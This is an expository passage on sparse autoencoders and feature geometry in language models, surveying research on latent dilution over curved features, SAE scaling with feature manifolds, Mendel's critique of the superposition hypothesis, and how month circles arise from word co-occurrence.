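For *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. For concepts such as colours, temperatures and years, it added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The variance explained kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the curve occupied, which indicates dilution. For temperature, one latent responded to cold weather at one end of the curve and another to extreme heat at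 the other. For years, most SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that responded to the decade.

These SAEs had 64 to 256 active latents per token. Allowing many active latents caused dilution in the artificial data, so the Llama result may not hold for much sparser SAEs.

If a curve has no single correct set of pieces, SAEs from different training runs can divide it differently. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is one reason the runs disagree. This explanation fits the earlier experiment in which SAEs reliably found a plane in artificial data but not the same directions within it.

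Researchers then have to work out which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues estimated how strongly each pair of latents tends to be active together, or to exclude each other, after accounting for the other latents. This grouped the latents for colours, days and temperature correctly, while cosine similarity between their directions did not. Engels and colleagues, however, found their circles with cosine similarity and found nothing interesting with a measure of joint activity. Bhalla and colleagues compared the methods on only nine latents, and the two teams measured joint activity differently, so neither approach is clearly better.

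### Whether common curves use up the latents

An SAE can keep reducing its error on a curve by dividing it more finely. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ask whether this could use up latents that rarer features need. They assume that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular spaces. If feature i occurs with frequency pᵢ and receives nᵢ latents, the total loss is

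p₁L(n₁) + p₂L(n₂) + …,

where L(nᵢ) is the loss on that feature when it occurs and the nᵢ add up to n, the size of the SAE.

If every feature is a single direction, one latent per feature is enough, and a larger SAE simply learns rarer features. Suppose instead that L falls gradually, as nᵢ^(−β), and that frequencies fall with rank as i^(−(1+α)). At the optimum, one more latent must reduce the total loss equally wherever it goes, which makes nᵢ proportional to

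i^(−(1+α)/(1+β)).

If β is larger than α, the number of features the SAE learns grows in proportion to n. If β is smaller, the most common features take a fixed share of the latents however large the SAE is, and the number of features learned grows only as n^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the most common feature alone would take about a third of the latents, and an SAE 100 times as large would learn only about 25 times as many features. Even in a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, an SAE with 100 million latents learned just 3 million features.

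Whether curved features use many latents in practice depends on their shape. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points at a fixed distance from the origin, such as points on a sphere, some shapes could take more than 10,000 latents before the loss stopped falling. When the distance also varied, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. Points on the circles that Engels and colleagues found also vary in distance from the origin, because the same concept can be more or less strongly active. This variation is the best reason to doubt that curved features use many latents in real SAEs.

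The other evidence is less clear. If many latents crowded onto one curve, their directions would be nearly identical. Michaud and colleagues found few such latents in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, and in the SAE they inspected more closely, each one's nearest neighbour was never active. They also measured how quickly the latents' frequencies fell with rank, and from slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 they estimated α at 0.5 to 0.7. But the slope in their formula is −(1+α), so these measurements would make α negative and put the SAEs in the harmless case. Neither estimate of α is reliable, because the frequencies of latents may differ from those of the model's features, and Michaud and colleagues leave the question open.

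The character-count latents also suggest that the problem is limited. Even in a dictionary of 10 million latents, ten represent a six-dimensional curve, which is close to two per dimension. Gurnee and colleagues found similar latents in dictionaries of other sizes, although some split by line width. The dilution in Llama shows that SAEs can use more latents than a curve needs, but not that the number keeps growing with SAE size. If it did, the slow improvement could contribute to the apparent error floor in GPT-4's SAEs.

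### Does the arrangement of directions matter?

Jake Mendel makes a broader criticism in Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024). According to the simplest version of the superposition hypothesis, the arrangement of feature directions doesn't matter as long as they are nearly perpendicular. If so, and if an SAE reconstructed activations perfectly and every latent had an accurate description, someone could build an equally useful activation space from the descriptions, using new random directions.

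Mendel argues that this copy would lose information. Random directions would not put the days of the week in order, which is the striking part of the circle result. They also would not reproduce the way real SAEs place related latents near one another. Copying the SAE's own directions would restore the arrangement but not explain it, just as copying a model's weights does not explain the model.

Mendel suggests that researchers might need a separate explanation for each structure, a general theory of how features are arranged to add to superposition, or a different theory altogether. To motivate the third option, he imagines a space in which distance measures difference in meaning. A sentence about blue boats would lie near sentences about other blue things and sentences about other boats. An SAE might find both clusters and reconstruct the space well, even though the clusters are only a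 consequence of how the space is organised.

In the comments on Mendel's post, one of the researchers who found the circles wrote that such structure did not seem to be everywhere. They had inspected about 2,000 clusters in Mistral 7B, and only those for days and months were clearly interesting. Mendel had anticipated this objection in the post, noting that circles are unusually easy to see because they lie in a plane. The character-count curve supports his point, since it needs six dimensions and the researchers who found it had to know what to look for.

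Mendel allows that a more sophisticated version of the hypothesis could specify the correlations between features. Another reader objected that this concedes too much, because the overlaps between all pairs of directions determine the entire arrangement apart from a rotation. But how often two features occur together in the text is different from how much their directions overlap in the model. If the rates of co-occurrence determined the overlaps, they would explain the arrangement.

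### Circles from correlated features

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that this can happen. They trained the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), on real text instead of independent features. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a block of Wikipedia text. Every word was a Boolean feature with one direction, yet when the network had 1,000 dimensions, the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order.

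The order of the months comes from the text, where January appears with February and December more often than with August. Without the ReLU, the best network keeps the d directions along which the data vary most, so the representations of words that occur together overlap. The interference between them often helps. "Christmas" is more likely to be present when "December" is, so a small positive signal from one to the other improves the reconstruction. When all twelve months are present, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel.

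Helpful interference also allows smaller weights. The total squared weight is m if each of m features gets its own direction of length 1, but only d if the network keeps just the d main directions of variation. A penalty on large weights therefore favours keeping only the main directions, and so does a narrow layer. In a test with 12 features whose correlations formed a cycle, a ReLU network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than 6 dimensions, in opposite pairs when it had 6 to 10, and perpendicular to one another when it had 12.

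This explains how an ordered circle can arise without any continuous variable, which fits the seven separate states that Gupta and colleagues found. It also brings the superposition hypothesis somewhat closer to Mendel's position, because the arrangement of the features now depends on their meaning. The evidence for language models is still indirect, since the toy network only reconstructs a list of words.

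Correlations can't explain every such structure. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to predict the direction from one US city to another, using data in which all pairs of cities were equally common. The network still learned a map. Keeping only the two map coordinates and averaging out the rest of the cities' representations reduced accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing the coordinates reduced it to 22%, roughly chance for four directions. This map exists because the network uses the coordinates in its calculation. The character-count curve seems to exist for the same reason, since attention heads transform it to compare two numbers.

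### Constructions that assume unstructured directions

The constructions' estimates of interference mostly assume that features' directions are unrelated to which features occur together. In the network that Prieto and colleagues trained on text, direction and co-occurrence are closely related, and some of the interference helps.

Structure also affects whether a feature can be read with a weighted sum or only with a threshold. If the seven days lie evenly spaced on a circle, neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62. Any weighted sum of the circle's two coordinates, plus a constant, that estimates whether it is Monday (1 if yes, 0 if no) will be off by at least about 0.40 on some day. The days therefore fail the strict read-off standard of Hänni and colleagues if the allowed error is smaller than that. A threshold can still identify Monday perfectly, because only one day is active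 at a time. Constructions that add up raw read-offs would fail on such features, but ones that apply a threshold first could work.

Even the number of features becomes ambiguous. The character counts could be described as 150 Boolean features in six dimensions, which would be extreme superposition, or as one six-dimensional feature, which need not involve superposition. The choice of description also affects how much computation a layer seems to perform. Comparing 150 counts with 150 widths would take 22,500 pairwise ANDs if each pair needed its own, but an attention head needs only one rotation and a comparison. The counting bound on computed features applies to arbitrary lists of ANDs, whereas this list is highly structured.

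The construction that embeds many small networks in a large one is the closest match, because each small network can have its own multi-dimensional representation. In its numerical test, correction layers could clean up the rotated vectors only if the angles came from a fixed set. Weekdays seem to meet that condition, but a finely graded quantity such as a character count would leave much less room for rounding.
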